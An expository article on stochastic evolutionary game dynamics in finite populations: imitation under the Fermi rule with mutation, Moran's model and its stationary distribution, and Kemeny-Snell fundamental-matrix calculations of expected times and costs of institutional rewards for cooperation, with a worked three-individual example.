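# Imitation and mutation in finite populations: transition probabilities, expected times and expected costs

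## How imitation and mutation move the number of cooperators

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread in a population when individuals who do well attract imitators or leave more offspring. Its simplest models of cooperation have a fixed number of individuals, N, and two strategies, cooperate and defect. From time to time, one individual reconsiders its strategy. It may copy another individual, and is more likely to do so if that individual earns more, or it may change strategy at random, which researchers call mutation even when no genes are involved. The number of cooperators therefore moves between 0 and N, changing by at most one at a time.

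Luck matters in a finite population. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that in an infinitely large population, a differential equation fixes in advance how the strategies' shares change, and a strategy that always earns less than its rival can only shrink. In a group of twenty, the worse strategy can spread to everyone through a run of lucky comparisons. We therefore describe a finite population with probabilities and averages, such as the average number of steps until everybody cooperates, or how much an institution that rewards cooperators should expect to spend before that happens. Calculating these starts with the probabilities that the number of cooperators rises, falls or stays the same in a single step.

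### The game

The population is well-mixed, meaning that any two individuals are equally likely to interact (as defined in Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008, *Strategy abundance in 2 × 2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*). It makes no difference which individuals cooperate, so the number of cooperators, j, describes the whole population. When j = 0 or j = N, the population is uniform, with everyone playing the same strategy.

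When two individuals meet, they play the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Two cooperators earn b − c each, and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets −c and the defector gets b. Everybody earns more if all cooperate than if all defect, yet each individual saves c by defecting, whatever the partner does.

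Each individual's payoff is its average over the N − 1 others. A cooperator has j − 1 other cooperators and N − j defectors to meet, and a defector has j cooperators and N − j − 1 other defectors. Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, write the two averages as

Π_C(j) = [(j − 1)(b − c) + (N − j)(−c)] / (N − 1) = (j − 1)b/(N − 1) − c

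Π_D(j) = jb/(N − 1)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the payoff difference:

Δ_j = Π_C(j) − Π_D(j) = −(c + b/(N − 1))

A cooperator's payoff is lower than a defector's by the same amount, however many cooperators (j) there are. The first part of the gap, c, is the cost of cooperating. The second part, b/(N − 1), arises because individuals do not play against themselves, so a defector has one more cooperator among its possible partners than a cooperator has. If individuals also played against themselves, a case that Antal and colleagues work out too, the gap would be just c. With b = 2, the second part is 1 in a population of three and 0.02 in a population of 101, so it matters mainly in small populations.

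Duong and colleagues show that the payoff difference is also constant in the public goods game, where members of a group pay into a common pot that grows by some factor before they share it equally. The difference varies with j in the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate and the best reply to a cooperator is to defect. The formulas below keep the subscript in Δ_j so that they also hold for games where the difference varies.

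An outside institution can narrow the payoff gap by adding an amount θ to every cooperator's payoff or taking θ from every defector's. The payoff difference in the donation game then becomes −(c + b/(N − 1)) + θ. From here on, Δ_j includes any such incentive.

### One step

Time runs in discrete steps, and each step gives one individual a chance to change.

1. Draw one member of the population at random. This is the focal individual.
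2. With probability μ, the mutation rate, the focal individual switches to the other strategy without looking at anybody's payoff, and the step is over.
3. Otherwise, draw a second individual at random as a role model. The focal individual adopts the role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × the role model's payoff advantage)).

The formula in the last item is the Fermi rule, named after a function from statistical physics. The number β ≥ 0 is the selection strength. At β = 0, the focal individual copies the role model with probability 1/2, whatever the payoffs are. As β grows, the focal individual becomes nearly certain to copy a role model with a higher payoff and nearly certain not to copy one with a lower payoff. For any finite β, though, it sometimes copies a strategy with a lower payoff. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*,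 interpret β as an inverse temperature, so a higher temperature means more random copying.

Under this rule, the odds of copying against not copying are exp(β × advantage), so each extra unit of payoff advantage multiplies the odds by exp(β). With β = ln 2, about 0.69, one unit of advantage doubles the odds and two units quadruple them.

The imitation rule depends only on differences in payoff, so adding the same amount to everyone's payoff changes nothing. Wu, García and colleagues (2013) point out in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* that this reduces the number of parameters, from the four entries in the payoff table to two for a game with two players and two strategies. The rule contains β and the payoffs only as a product, so the population's behavior doesn't change if all payoffs double and β halves.

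Values of β are hard to compare across papers because the strength of selection also depends on how payoffs are calculated. Traulsen and colleagues add up an individual's payoffs over all its partners instead of averaging them, which makes every payoff difference N − 1 times larger and selection correspondingly stronger at the same β. Sometimes researchers choose β for convenience. In *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, Smit and Santos (2026) model service providers choosing between high and low effort. They aim for a β that puts the product of β and the payoff difference near 1, which keeps the copying probability away from the flat ends of the curve, where it hardly responds to payoff.

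Mutation covers error, whim and experiment. It is usually rare in genetics, but μ need not be tiny in a model of social learning. Antal and colleagues expect fairly high mutation rates there because people often try new strategies.

### The transition probabilities

For the cooperator count to rise from j to j + 1, the focal individual has to be a defector who turns into a cooperator. The chance of drawing a defector is (N − j)/N. That defector then has two ways to change. It mutates with probability μ. Or, with probability 1 − μ, it looks for a role model, finds a cooperator with probability j/N, and copies it with the Fermi probability for an advantage of Δ_j. Putting these together,

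T_j⁺ = ((N − j)/N) × [μ + (1 − μ) × (j/N) / (1 + exp(−βΔ_j))]

The count falls when the focal individual is a cooperator who becomes a defector. Cooperators and defectors trade places in the argument, and the role model's advantage is now −Δ_j:

T_j⁻ = (j/N) × [μ + (1 − μ) × ((N − j)/N) / (1 + exp(βΔ_j))]

The number of cooperators stays the same with probability 1 − T_j⁺ − T_j⁻. This happens whenever the focal individual and its role model play the same strategy, or when the focal individual does not copy the role model. Duong and colleagues use these transition probabilities for arbitrary mutation rates and include the incentive in the payoff difference.

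The difference T_j⁺ − T_j⁻ is the sum of a mutation term and a copying term. The mutation term, μ(1 − 2j/N), is positive when cooperators are in the minority and negative when they are in the majority, so mutation pushes their number towards N/2 whatever the game is. The copying term, (1 − μ) × j(N − j)/N² × tanh(βΔ_j/2), has the sign of Δ_j, so copying pushes towards whichever strategy earns more. For a given Δ_j, this push is strongest when the population is evenly split, because two randomly drawn individuals are then most likely to differ.

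The number of cooperators is now a Markov chain, a process that moves among states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. The textbook chapter *Markov Chains* uses R. A. Howard's image of a frog jumping between lily pads. Here the pads lie in a row, numbered 0 to N, and the frog can reach only the next pad on either side, which makes the process a birth-death chain.

Its probabilities fit into a matrix P with a row for the present state and a column for the next one:

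| From \ to | 0 | 1 | 2 | ⋯ | N − 1 | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − T_0⁺ | T_0⁺ | 0 | ⋯ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | T_1⁻ | 1 − T_1⁻ − T_1⁺ | T_1⁺ | ⋯ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | T_2⁻ | 1 − T_2⁻ − T_2⁺ | ⋯ | 0 | 0 |
| ⋮ | ⋮ | ⋮ | ⋮ | ⋱ | ⋮ | ⋮ |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⋯ | T_N⁻ | 1 − T_N⁻ |

Every row of the matrix sums to 1. The matrix is tridiagonal, so only the main diagonal and the two diagonals next to it can have nonzero entries. This keeps the later calculations of expected times and costs manageable.

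### With and without mutation

When μ = 0, the bracket in T_j⁺ contains only the copying term, which has a factor of j/N. At j = 0 there are no cooperators to copy, so T_0⁺ = 0. Similarly, T_N⁻ = 0 because there are no defectors to copy at j = N. Both uniform populations are therefore absorbing states, which LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* defines as states that the chain cannot leave. For 0 < j < N, T_j⁺ and T_j⁻ are both positive as long as β is finite, so a mixed population can reach either uniform state and eventually reaches one of them.

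If μ is positive, the ends are no longer traps, because T_0⁺ = T_N⁻ = μ. In every other state, T_j⁺ is at least μ(N − j)/N and T_j⁻ is at least μj/N. The chain can therefore get from any count i to any count k by taking |i − k| steps in the right direction. The probability of that route may be very small, but it is positive because every step has positive probability.

What we can usefully ask therefore depends on μ. Without mutation, the population eventually has either no cooperators or only cooperators, and we can ask which outcome occurs and how long it takes. With mutation, the population never settles permanently, so we ask what share of the time it spends in each state, or how long it takes to first reach a particular state.

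### A population of three

The smallest population that shows all of this has N = 3. Let b = 2, c = 1, β = ln 2 and μ = 0.1. A cooperator then earns 1 + 2/2 = 2 less than a defector. Suppose an institution pays each cooperator a bonus of θ = 1. Defectors still earn one unit more, so Δ = −1 in every state.

With these numbers, exp(−βΔ) = 2. A defector who compares itself with a cooperator copies it with probability 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, and a cooperator who compares itself with a defector copies it with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Without the bonus, these probabilities would be 1/5 and 4/5. The bonus makes cooperators much more likely to be copied, but cooperation becomes the better strategy only if the bonus exceeds 2.

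Take the state with one cooperator. The count rises with probability

T_1⁺ = (2/3) × [0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3) × (1/3)] = (2/3) × 0.2 = 2/15

and falls with probability

T_1⁻ = (1/3) × [0.1 + 0.9 × (2/3) × (2/3)] = (1/3) × 0.5 = 1/6

With two cooperators, T_2⁺ = (1/3) × [0.1 + 0.9 × (2/3) × (1/3)] = 1/10 and T_2⁻ = (2/3) × [0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3) × (2/3)] = 1/5. At the ends only mutation is at work, so T_0⁺ = T_3⁻ = 1/10. The full matrix is:

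| From \ to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 7/10 | 2/15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/5 | 7/10 | 1/10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/10 | 9/10 |

In each step, the number of cooperators stays the same with probability 7/10 in the mixed states and 9/10 in the uniform ones. The probability of going from no cooperators to three in three steps is 1/10 × 2/15 × 1/10 = 1/750, and the probability of the reverse change in three steps is 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/6 = 1/300.

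Mutation lets the population leave the all-defector and all-cooperator states, and here it also changes the relative chances of a fall and a rise when there is one cooperator. With μ = 0, the number of cooperators would be twice as likely to fall as to rise in both mixed states (4/27 against 2/27), because the ratio T_j⁻/T_j⁺ is then exp(−βΔ_j). With μ = 0.1, the ratio is still 2 when there are two cooperators, but it is only 5/4 when there is one, because two defectors could mutate into cooperators and only one cooperator could mutate into a defector.

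### Two meanings of the mutation rate

In the step above, a mutant always changes strategy. Many papers use μ for something weaker. In Antal and colleagues a mutant draws one of the two strategies at random. Half the time it draws the one it already had, so it switches with probability μ/2 only. Anyone who takes a mutation rate from one paper and a formula from another will get wrong numbers without any warning sign. For the population of three, with the rate at 0.1 in both cases:

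| Convention | T_0⁺ | T_1⁺ | T_1⁻ | T_2⁺ | T_2⁻ | T_3⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant always switches | 1/10 | 2/15 | 1/6 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| Mutant draws at random | 1/20 | 1/10 | 3/20 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/20 |

A uniform population lasts twice as long under the second convention: 20 steps on average instead of 10.

Let ν be the mutation rate in a model with random draws. The balance between mutation and copying is the same in the two models when μ = ν/(2 − ν). Halving ν gives almost the right μ, but not exactly, because ν also determines how often individuals copy. For μ = 0.1, the matching ν is 2/11, or about 0.18, rather than 0.2. Every transition probability in the random-draw model is then 10/11 of its counterpart, so the population spends the same share of its time in each state but takes 10% longer on average to reach one state from another.

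The discrepancy is largest with two strategies and shrinks as the number of strategies grows, because a mutant that draws at random from k strategies changes its strategy with probability (k − 1)/k. In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, for example, mutants draw from all the strategies that take the previous round into account, so few of them draw the one they already had.

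Recent papers define mutation in different ways. Smit and Santos have a mutant switch to the other strategy, as here. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) gives each target strategy its own mutation rate. If both rates are 0.1 in a game with two strategies, an individual switches by mutation with probability 0.1 but copies with probability 0.8, compared with 0.9 in the model above. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies three strategies and describes a mutant as drawing at random from the available ones, which would give each strategy a third of the mutation rate. However, its formula gives half the rate to each of the two strategies that the mutant does not yet have, so in the calculation a mutant always switches.

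Set-ups also differ in how they choose the role model. The formulas above assume that it comes from the whole population, so the focal individual sometimes draws itself and nothing happens. Zhou and colleagues draw it from the others only, which multiplies the copying terms by N/(N − 1). Without mutation, this only speeds up the process. With mutation, it also makes copying more frequent relative to mutation. The effect is large in a population of three, where T_1⁺ rises from 2/15 to 1/6 and T_1⁻ from 1/6 to 7/30. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) mentions another variant of the update, which changes the transition probabilities by a factor of 2 and therefore also changes the time until one strategy has taken over.

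Authors often use "Moran process" loosely for copying models of this kind, as Smit and Santos do. In Moran's genetic model, however, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces another individual.

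## 1958 to 1962: Moran's genetic model and its long-run distribution under mutation

Geneticists studied chains like this one long before anyone used them to study cooperation. In 1958 P. A. P. Moran, a statistician at the Australian National University, published *Random processes in genetics*. It describes a population of fixed size N in which every individual carries one of two variants of a gene. At each step, one randomly chosen individual has an offspring and one randomly chosen individual dies. The individual that dies can be the parent but not the newborn. The newborn has its parent's variant unless it mutates to the other one. Neither variant has an advantage in this model. Researchers began using fitness that depends on a game in such models only decades later.

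Let j be the number of individuals with the first variant, and let u be the probability that a newborn mutates, the same in both directions. For j to rise, a carrier of the second variant must die, which has probability (N − j)/N, and the newborn must have the first variant. The newborn gets it from a parent of that kind without mutating, with probability (1 − u)j/N, or from a parent of the other kind by mutating, with probability u(N − j)/N. So

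T_j⁺ = ((N − j)/N) × [u + (1 − 2u) × j/N]

For copying at β = 0, the bracket is μ + ((1 − μ)/2) × j/N. It has the same form as the bracket in Moran's model, where a death followed by a birth corresponds to an individual changing strategy. The coefficients differ because an individual that ignores payoffs copies its role model only half the time, whereas a newborn always has a parent. The balance between mutation and copying is the same in both models when u/(1 − 2u) = 2μ/(1 − μ), which makes u roughly 2μ when both are small.

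### One birth at a time

Before 1958, the standard model was what geneticists now call the Wright-Fisher model, after Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher. It replaces the whole population at once, with the parent of each of the N newborns drawn independently from the old generation. The count can therefore move from any mixed state to any other state in a single step. For N = 100, the transition matrix has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries, all nonzero when there is mutation, while Moran's matrix has at most 301 nonzero entries, all on the three central diagonals.

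Because of that difference, Moran could find the exact long-run distribution for the one-birth model. With mutation in both directions, the Wright-Fisher chain also has a stationary distribution, but nobody knows a simple explicit form for it. Ewens (2006), in *Mathematical Population Genetics*, derives its mean exactly and its variance approximately. Harper and Fryer (2013), in *Stationary Stability for Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations*, point out that a computer can find the distribution fairly efficiently for any given parameters, even in relatively large populations.

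Moran explained this simplification in a later paper, *Some general results on random walks, with genetic applications*. A chain that moves one state at a time can get from i to a higher state j only by passing through every state in between, so a long journey breaks up into short ones that are much easier to study.

Moran found that, without mutation, a population in his model loses its variety twice as fast as in Wright's models, counting N births as one generation. This is because the change in the count over a generation has about twice the variance. Starting from a count of j, one Wright-Fisher generation changes the count with variance j(N − j)/N. In Moran's model the count goes up with probability j(N − j)/N² and down with the same probability, so one step has variance 2j(N − j)/N², and N steps have about 2j(N − j)/N.

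### The balance between neighbouring states

The stationary distribution π gives the long-run share of time in each state. To find it, watch the chain cross between j and j + 1. After going up from j to j + 1, it cannot make that same move again until it has come back down from j + 1 to j. Upward and downward crossings therefore alternate, and over any stretch of time their numbers differ by at most one. In the long run the chain makes the upward move in a share π_j T_j⁺ of all steps and the downward move in a share π_(j+1) T_(j+1)⁻, so the two must be equal:

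π_j T_j⁺ = π_(j+1) T_(j+1)⁻

Dividing gives π_(j+1)/π_j = T_j⁺/T_(j+1)⁻, and multiplying these ratios from state 0 upwards gives

π_j = π_0 × (T_0⁺ × T_1⁺ × ⋯ × T_(j−1)⁺) / (T_1⁻ × T_2⁻ × ⋯ × T_j⁻)

The shares sum to 1, which gives the value of π_0. This derivation holds for any game, copying rule or mutation rate, as long as the chain moves by at most one state per step and every T in the formula is positive.

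Probabilists call the balance equation detailed balance, and they call a chain that satisfies it reversible. Once such a chain has reached its long-run distribution, its behaviour is statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. Ewens notes that Moran's model with mutation is reversible but the Wright-Fisher model is not, and that reversibility matters to geneticists because they often observe a present population and want to infer its past.

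The crossing argument requires the states to lie in a row. With three strategies, the population can go round in a loop, and it may do so more often in one direction than the other. Whether this happens can depend on how selection acts in the model. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Selection Mechanisms, Stationary Distributions, and Reversibility in Multiallelic Moran Models*, compared three versions of a Moran model in which selection affects which of two parents an offspring copies, which mate an individual gets, or who dies. With three or more variants of unequal fitness, detailed balance generally fails in the first two versions but holds in the third. With two variants, it holds in all three, though the resulting distributions differ.

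### Copying without selection

At β = 0, the transition probabilities simplify if we write a = 2Nμ/(1 − μ):

T_j⁺ = ((1 − μ)/(2N²)) × (N − j)(j + a)

T_(j+1)⁻ = ((1 − μ)/(2N²)) × (j + 1)(N − j − 1 + a)

The common factor cancels in the ratio, leaving

π_(j+1)/π_j = (N − j)(j + a) / [(j + 1)(N − j − 1 + a)]

Let R(x, k) stand for the product x(x + 1)⋯(x + k − 1), with R(x, 0) = 1, and C(N, j) for the number of ways to choose j individuals out of N. Multiplying the ratios gives

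π_j = C(N, j) × R(a, j) × R(a, N − j) / R(2a, N)

This is the beta-binomial distribution with both parameters equal to a. In *From invasion to replacement*, Sant and Valentić (2026) give a short proof of the corresponding result for Moran's model by the same method, with unequal parameters if mutation is more frequent in one direction. With equal parameters, the distribution is also that of the number of heads in N tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, p, is drawn once from a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(a−1).

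To see the shape, subtract the denominator of the ratio from its numerator. Most terms cancel and the difference is (a − 1)(N − 1 − 2j). If a = 1, it is zero for every j, so all N + 1 states are equally likely. If a is larger than 1, π rises up to the middle and then falls, giving a hump around N/2. If a is smaller than 1, it falls and then rises, giving a U with its peaks at the two uniform populations. The condition a = 1 means 2Nμ = 1 − μ, or

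μ = 1/(2N + 1)

The order of magnitude, 1/N, comes from comparing how often two events happen as we trace the strategies of two members of the population back to their sources. In any one step, one of the two mutates with probability 2μ/N. One of them copies the other with probability (1 − μ)/N², because the step picks one of them as the focal individual with probability 2/N and the other as the role model with probability 1/N, no mutation occurs with probability 1 − μ, and the focal individual then copies with probability 1/2. The first probability divided by the second is exactly a. When μ is much smaller than 1/N, the two members nearly always trace back to a common source before either has mutated, so they have the same strategy. When μ is much larger than 1/N, a mutation usually comes first, and their strategies are close to independent.

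The race also gives the probability F that two members agree. Copying comes first with probability 1/(1 + a), and then they agree. Mutation comes first with probability a/(1 + a), and then they agree only if they disagreed before it, which has probability 1 − F. Solving for F gives (1 + a)/(1 + 2a). Ewens finds an approximation of the same form for the Wright-Fisher model.

For N = 100:

| μ | a | Share of time with a uniform population | Probability that two members agree |
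|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.0005 | 0.1 | 61% | 92% |
| 1/201 (about 0.005) | 1 | 2% | 67% |
| 0.048 | 10 | about 2 in a billion | 52% |

The long-run distribution changes shape at the flat point, μ = 1/201, but everybody plays the same strategy only 2% of the time there, because only two of the 101 equally likely states are uniform. That share reaches one half only when μ falls to about 0.0007, a seventh of the flat rate. For small a, the share of time with both strategies present is roughly a × (ln N + 0.58), so larger populations need a mutation rate somewhat further below 1/N before mixed states become rare.

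The flat point also depends on the definition of mutation. It is 1/(2N + 1) when mutants always switch, 1/(N + 1) when they draw one of the two strategies at random, and 1/(N + 2) for mutation at birth in Moran's model. Harper and Fryer (2018), in *Entropic Equilibria Selection of Stationary Extrema in Finite Populations*, call a rate of about 1/N typical. One of their examples, with two strategies, 30 individuals and mutation at birth, has a rate of 1/30, close to the neutral flat point of 1/32. Real genes often lie well below the flat point. *The Expected Sample Allele Frequencies from Populations of Changing Size* (2023) discusses an approximation in which new mutations arise only in uniform populations. The approximation agrees with simulations when expected heterozygosity, a measure of how often two copies of a gene differ, is below 0.025. The protein-coding genes of most eukaryotes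 (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) meet this condition.

Economists know the U-shaped distribution from Kirman's (1993) *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment*. Ants given two identical food sources crowd around one and after a while turn to the other, and people choosing between restaurants behave similarly. Kirman explained both with a model of random recruitment, in which a crowd can form or move even if neither source is better. On average, half the ants are at each source, but they are rarely split evenly at any given time.

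### The whole course of time

The stationary distribution leaves out how quickly the population forgets its starting point. Samuel Karlin and James McGregor of Stanford University settled that for Moran's model in continuous time. Karlin and McGregor (1962), in *On a Genetics Model of Moran*, solved the model exactly, so that there is a formula for the probability of going from any count i to any count j in any time t. In the form that Sant and Valentić use, with time scaled here so that one birth occurs per unit of time on average, it is

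P(i → j in time t) = π_j × [1 + Σ exp(−r_n t) × H_n(i) × H_n(j) / h_n]

where the sum runs from n = 1 to N. The H_n are Hahn polynomials, a family known from the theory of orthogonal functions, and the h_n are constants that set their scale. With equal mutation in both directions, the rates are

r_n = 2nu/N + n(n − 1)(1 − 2u)/N²

Every term in the sum decays to zero, leaving π_j. The decay rates can be written down here, which is unusual. Moran remarked that even when the birth and death rates are very simple, the decay rates tend to be complicated and hard to evaluate.

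The slowest rate, r_1 = 2u/N, does not depend on copying. This is easiest to see in the imitation model at β = 0, where copying raises the count as often as it lowers it. Only mutation moves the average, by μ(1 − 2j/N) per step, so the average's distance from N/2 shrinks by a fraction 2μ/N per step. With N = 100 and μ = 0.005, this distance takes about 6,900 steps to halve. More frequent copying would make the count fluctuate more without bringing its average to N/2 any sooner. *Schrödinger's ants* (2020) gives a matching result for Kirman's model. It finds that when the ants mostly visit one source at a time, the time between switches depends on how often ants change source spontaneously, not on how often they recruit each other.

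Researchers still derive new results of this kind from Moran's model. Sant and Valentić divide the population's history into invasions, each of which begins when a mutant appears in a uniform population and usually dies out. Their formulas give the number of failed invasions before one variant replaces the other, how far each one spread and how long it lasted.

### The population of three

The product formula works just as well with selection. For the population of three with b = 2, c = 1, a bonus of 1, β = ln 2 and μ = 0.1, the ratios between neighbouring states are

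π_1/π_0 = T_0⁺/T_1⁻ = (1/10)/(1/6) = 3/5

π_2/π_1 = T_1⁺/T_2⁻ = (2/15)/(1/5) = 2/3

π_3/π_2 = T_2⁺/T_3⁻ = (1/10)/(1/10) = 1

Relative to state 0, the four states have weights 1, 3/5, 2/5 and 2/5. These add up to 12/5, so

π = (5/12, 1/4, 1/6, 1/6)

As a check, the chain should enter state 1 as often as it leaves. It enters from state 0 with probability 5/12 × 1/10 and from state 2 with probability 1/6 × 1/5, for a total of 3/40. It leaves with probability 1/4 × (1/6 + 2/15), which is also 3/40.

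The average number of cooperators is 1/4 + 2/6 + 3/6 = 13/12, so in the long run 13/36 of the individuals, about 36%, cooperate. Without the bonus, the same calculation gives 26%. With β = 0, the share would be half and the distribution would be (2/7, 3/14, 3/14, 2/7), which is a shallow U because μ = 0.1 is below 1/7, the value at which the distribution is flat. Selection replaces the U with a distribution weighted towards defection. Researchers studied much later how far the cooperators' share moves when μ changes as well.

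Since the payoff difference is the same in every state, there is also a closed formula. Braha and de Aguiar derive one for a model in which an offspring copies one of two parents with odds given by their fitnesses, which is the Fermi rule if fitness is the exponential of β times payoff. Adapted to the step used here,

π_j is proportional to C(N, j) × R(a_C, j) × R(a_D, N − j) × exp(βΔj)

with a_C = Nμ(1 + exp(−βΔ))/(1 − μ) and a_D = Nμ(1 + exp(βΔ))/(1 − μ). In the example a_C = 1 and a_D = 1/2, and the formula gives the same four shares.

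Harper and Fryer (2018) note that 1/π_j, the reciprocal of state j's long-run share, is the average number of steps until the chain is next in state j. This average is 6 steps for full cooperation. It includes the many steps in which the chain stays where it is, each counted as a return after one step. Spells of full cooperation last 10 steps on average and fill a sixth of the time, so the gaps between them average 50 steps. Spells of full defection also last 10 steps on average, but the gaps between them average only 14.

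## From 1960: the fundamental matrix and the calculation of expected times and costs

The long-run distribution does not give the average wait until everybody cooperates, or the amount an institution can expect to pay in bonuses before then. The standard way to calculate such quantities comes from the textbook *Finite Markov Chains* by John Kemeny and Laurie Snell (1976, first published in 1960).

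Textbooks at the time usually expressed these quantities as infinite series or through eigenvalues, which determine decay rates like those in Karlin and McGregor's solution. Kemeny and Snell derived them all from a "fundamental matrix", which for a process that stops contains the expected number of visits to each state. They found the result simpler than the eigenvalue version in every case. They presumed this was because the entries of a fundamental matrix have a direct probabilistic meaning and eigenvalues do not. The method also suited computers, and they wrote two programs for the IBM 704, one for chains that end in an absorbing state and one for chains that keep moving.

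### Counting visits before a stop

Suppose we want to know what happens before the population first reaches some state, such as full cooperation. Kemeny and Snell make that state absorbing. The altered chain behaves like the original until it reaches that state, so the expected time and cost of getting there are the same in both chains. The same method works with several stopping states.

Delete the rows and columns of the stopping states from the transition matrix P, and call the remaining matrix Q. The entry of Qⁿ in row i and column j is the probability that a population that started in state i is in state j after n steps and has not yet stopped. Adding these probabilities over all n gives the expected number of steps that it spends in j before stopping:

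F = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + ⋯

Here I is the identity matrix, which counts the starting position as one visit. A step that changes nothing counts as another visit to the same state.

To see that the sum is finite, take the population of three with full cooperation as the target. From any state, it has at least a 1/750 chance of getting there within three steps. The probability that it is still on its way after 3k steps is therefore at most (749/750)^k, which shrinks to zero. The same argument works for any chain that can reach a stopping state from everywhere. We can then find the sum in the same way as for an ordinary geometric series. Multiplying out,

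(I − Q)(I + Q + Q² + ⋯ + Qⁿ) = I − Qⁿ⁺¹

and because the last term vanishes as n grows,

F = (I − Q)⁻¹

F is the fundamental matrix for a process that stops. The expected time to stop from state i is the sum of row i of F, since every step before the stop is a visit to some state. The vector of expected times is therefore F·1, where 1 is a column of ones.

Let s_j be the cost of a step that begins in state j, averaged over the possible next states if the cost depends on where the step leads. The expected total cost from state i is calculated like the expected time, but with each visit to state j weighted by s_j, so the column of expected costs is F·s. The total includes the starting state but not the stopping state.

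The same result follows from looking one step ahead. The expected cost x_i from state i is the cost of the present step plus the expected cost from wherever the population goes next:

x_i = s_i + Σ_k Q_ik x_k

Setting every s_i to 1 gives the expected times. For one set of costs, solving these equations directly is quicker than calculating all of F, but F can be reused for any other set.

### From no cooperators to three

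In the population of three (b = 2, c = 1, a bonus of 1, β = ln 2 and μ = 0.1), stopping at state 3 leaves states 0, 1 and 2, and

| I − Q | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/10 | −1/10 | 0 |
| 1 | −1/6 | 3/10 | −2/15 |
| 2 | 0 | −1/5 | 3/10 |

The institution pays 1 to each cooperator in each step, so the costs are s = (0, 1, 2). Inverting the matrix gives the visits, and from them the times and costs:

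| Starting state | Steps in state 0 | Steps in state 1 | Steps in state 2 | Total steps to state 3 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 22.5 | 10 | 80 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 10 | 70 | 42.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 50 | 35 |

As a check, multiplying the first row of I − Q by the first column of visits gives 47.5/10 − 37.5/10 = 1, as it should.

The expected cost is the same from states 0 and 1 because the institution pays nothing until the first cooperator appears, which takes ten steps on average. From state 2, with only one defector left, the population still takes 50 steps on average to reach full cooperation. It is twice as likely to lose a cooperator as to gain the last one, and it spends half of those 50 steps with no cooperators.

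Without the bonus, the same calculation gives an average of 136 steps from state 0 to state 3. The institution therefore pays 42.5 on average to reach full cooperation 56 steps sooner. Keeping the bonus going once everyone cooperates costs another 3 per step.

Researchers in evolutionary game theory often call the entries of F sojourn times. Altrock, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games*, calculate each one as the probability of reaching a state multiplied by the average number of steps spent there after reaching it. For example, a population in state 2 returns to state 0 before reaching state 3 with probability 10/19. A population starting in state 0 spends 47.5 steps there on average, so the sojourn time in state 0 starting from state 2 is 10/19 × 47.5 = 25 steps.

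### Why mutation makes the total cost infinite

The same formula cannot be applied to all N + 1 states, because I − P has no inverse. Every row of P sums to 1, so every row of I − P sums to 0, and multiplying I − P by a column of ones gives a column of zeros. A matrix that turns a nonzero column into zeros has no inverse. Software that works with rounded decimals may fail to detect this and return an "inverse" with enormous, meaningless entries.

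With mutation, the population returns to every state repeatedly, so the expected number of visits to each state is infinite, and an institution that pays bonuses forever pays an infinite total. Without mutation, the population settles, but if it settles on full cooperation, the payments continue unless the institution ends them.

To get a finite number, we have to choose either a point at which to stop counting or a way of comparing costs that never end. Four choices are common, and they give very different answers:

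| Meaning of "expected cost" | Calculation | Population of three |
|---|---|---|
| Total until a chosen state | F·s, stopping at that state | 42.5 from state 0 to state 3 |
| Total until either uniform population | F·s, stopping at states 0 and N | 205/19, about 10.8, from state 1 or 2 with equal chance |
| Average per step over unlimited time | Σ_j π_j s_j | 13/12, about 1.08 |
| Extra cost of one starting state over another | Poisson equation (below) | 44.17 more from state 3 than from state 0 |

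### Stopping at either uniform population

The second choice covers one period in which both strategies are present. The population starts with a lone cooperator or a lone defector, and counting stops as soon as everyone plays the same strategy. Only states 1 and 2 remain, and the fundamental matrix is

| Starting state | Steps in state 1 | Steps in state 2 | Total steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
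| 1 | 90/19 | 40/19 | 130/19 | 170/19 |
| 2 | 60/19 | 90/19 | 150/19 | 240/19 |

If the two starting states are equally likely, the expected cost is (170/19 + 240/19)/2 = 205/19.

F also gives the probability of stopping in each uniform state. In a chapter on LibreTexts, Charles Grinstead and Snell multiply F by a matrix R, which contains the one-step probabilities of moving from the remaining states to the stopping states. The process reaches full cooperation first with probability 40/19 × 1/10 = 4/19 from state 1 and 90/19 × 1/10 = 9/19 from state 2.

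We may also want the cost of only those runs that end in full cooperation. For this, Altrock and colleagues multiply the expected visits to each state by the probability of ending in full cooperation from that state, and divide by the same probability for the starting state. For runs that begin with a lone cooperator, this leaves the 90/19 steps in state 1 unchanged and raises the steps in state 2 from 40/19 to 40/19 × 9/4 = 90/19. These runs cost 270/19, or about 14.2, on average, compared with 8.9 for all runs from the same start. An institution that budgets for the average run will usually spend more than planned when its policy works.

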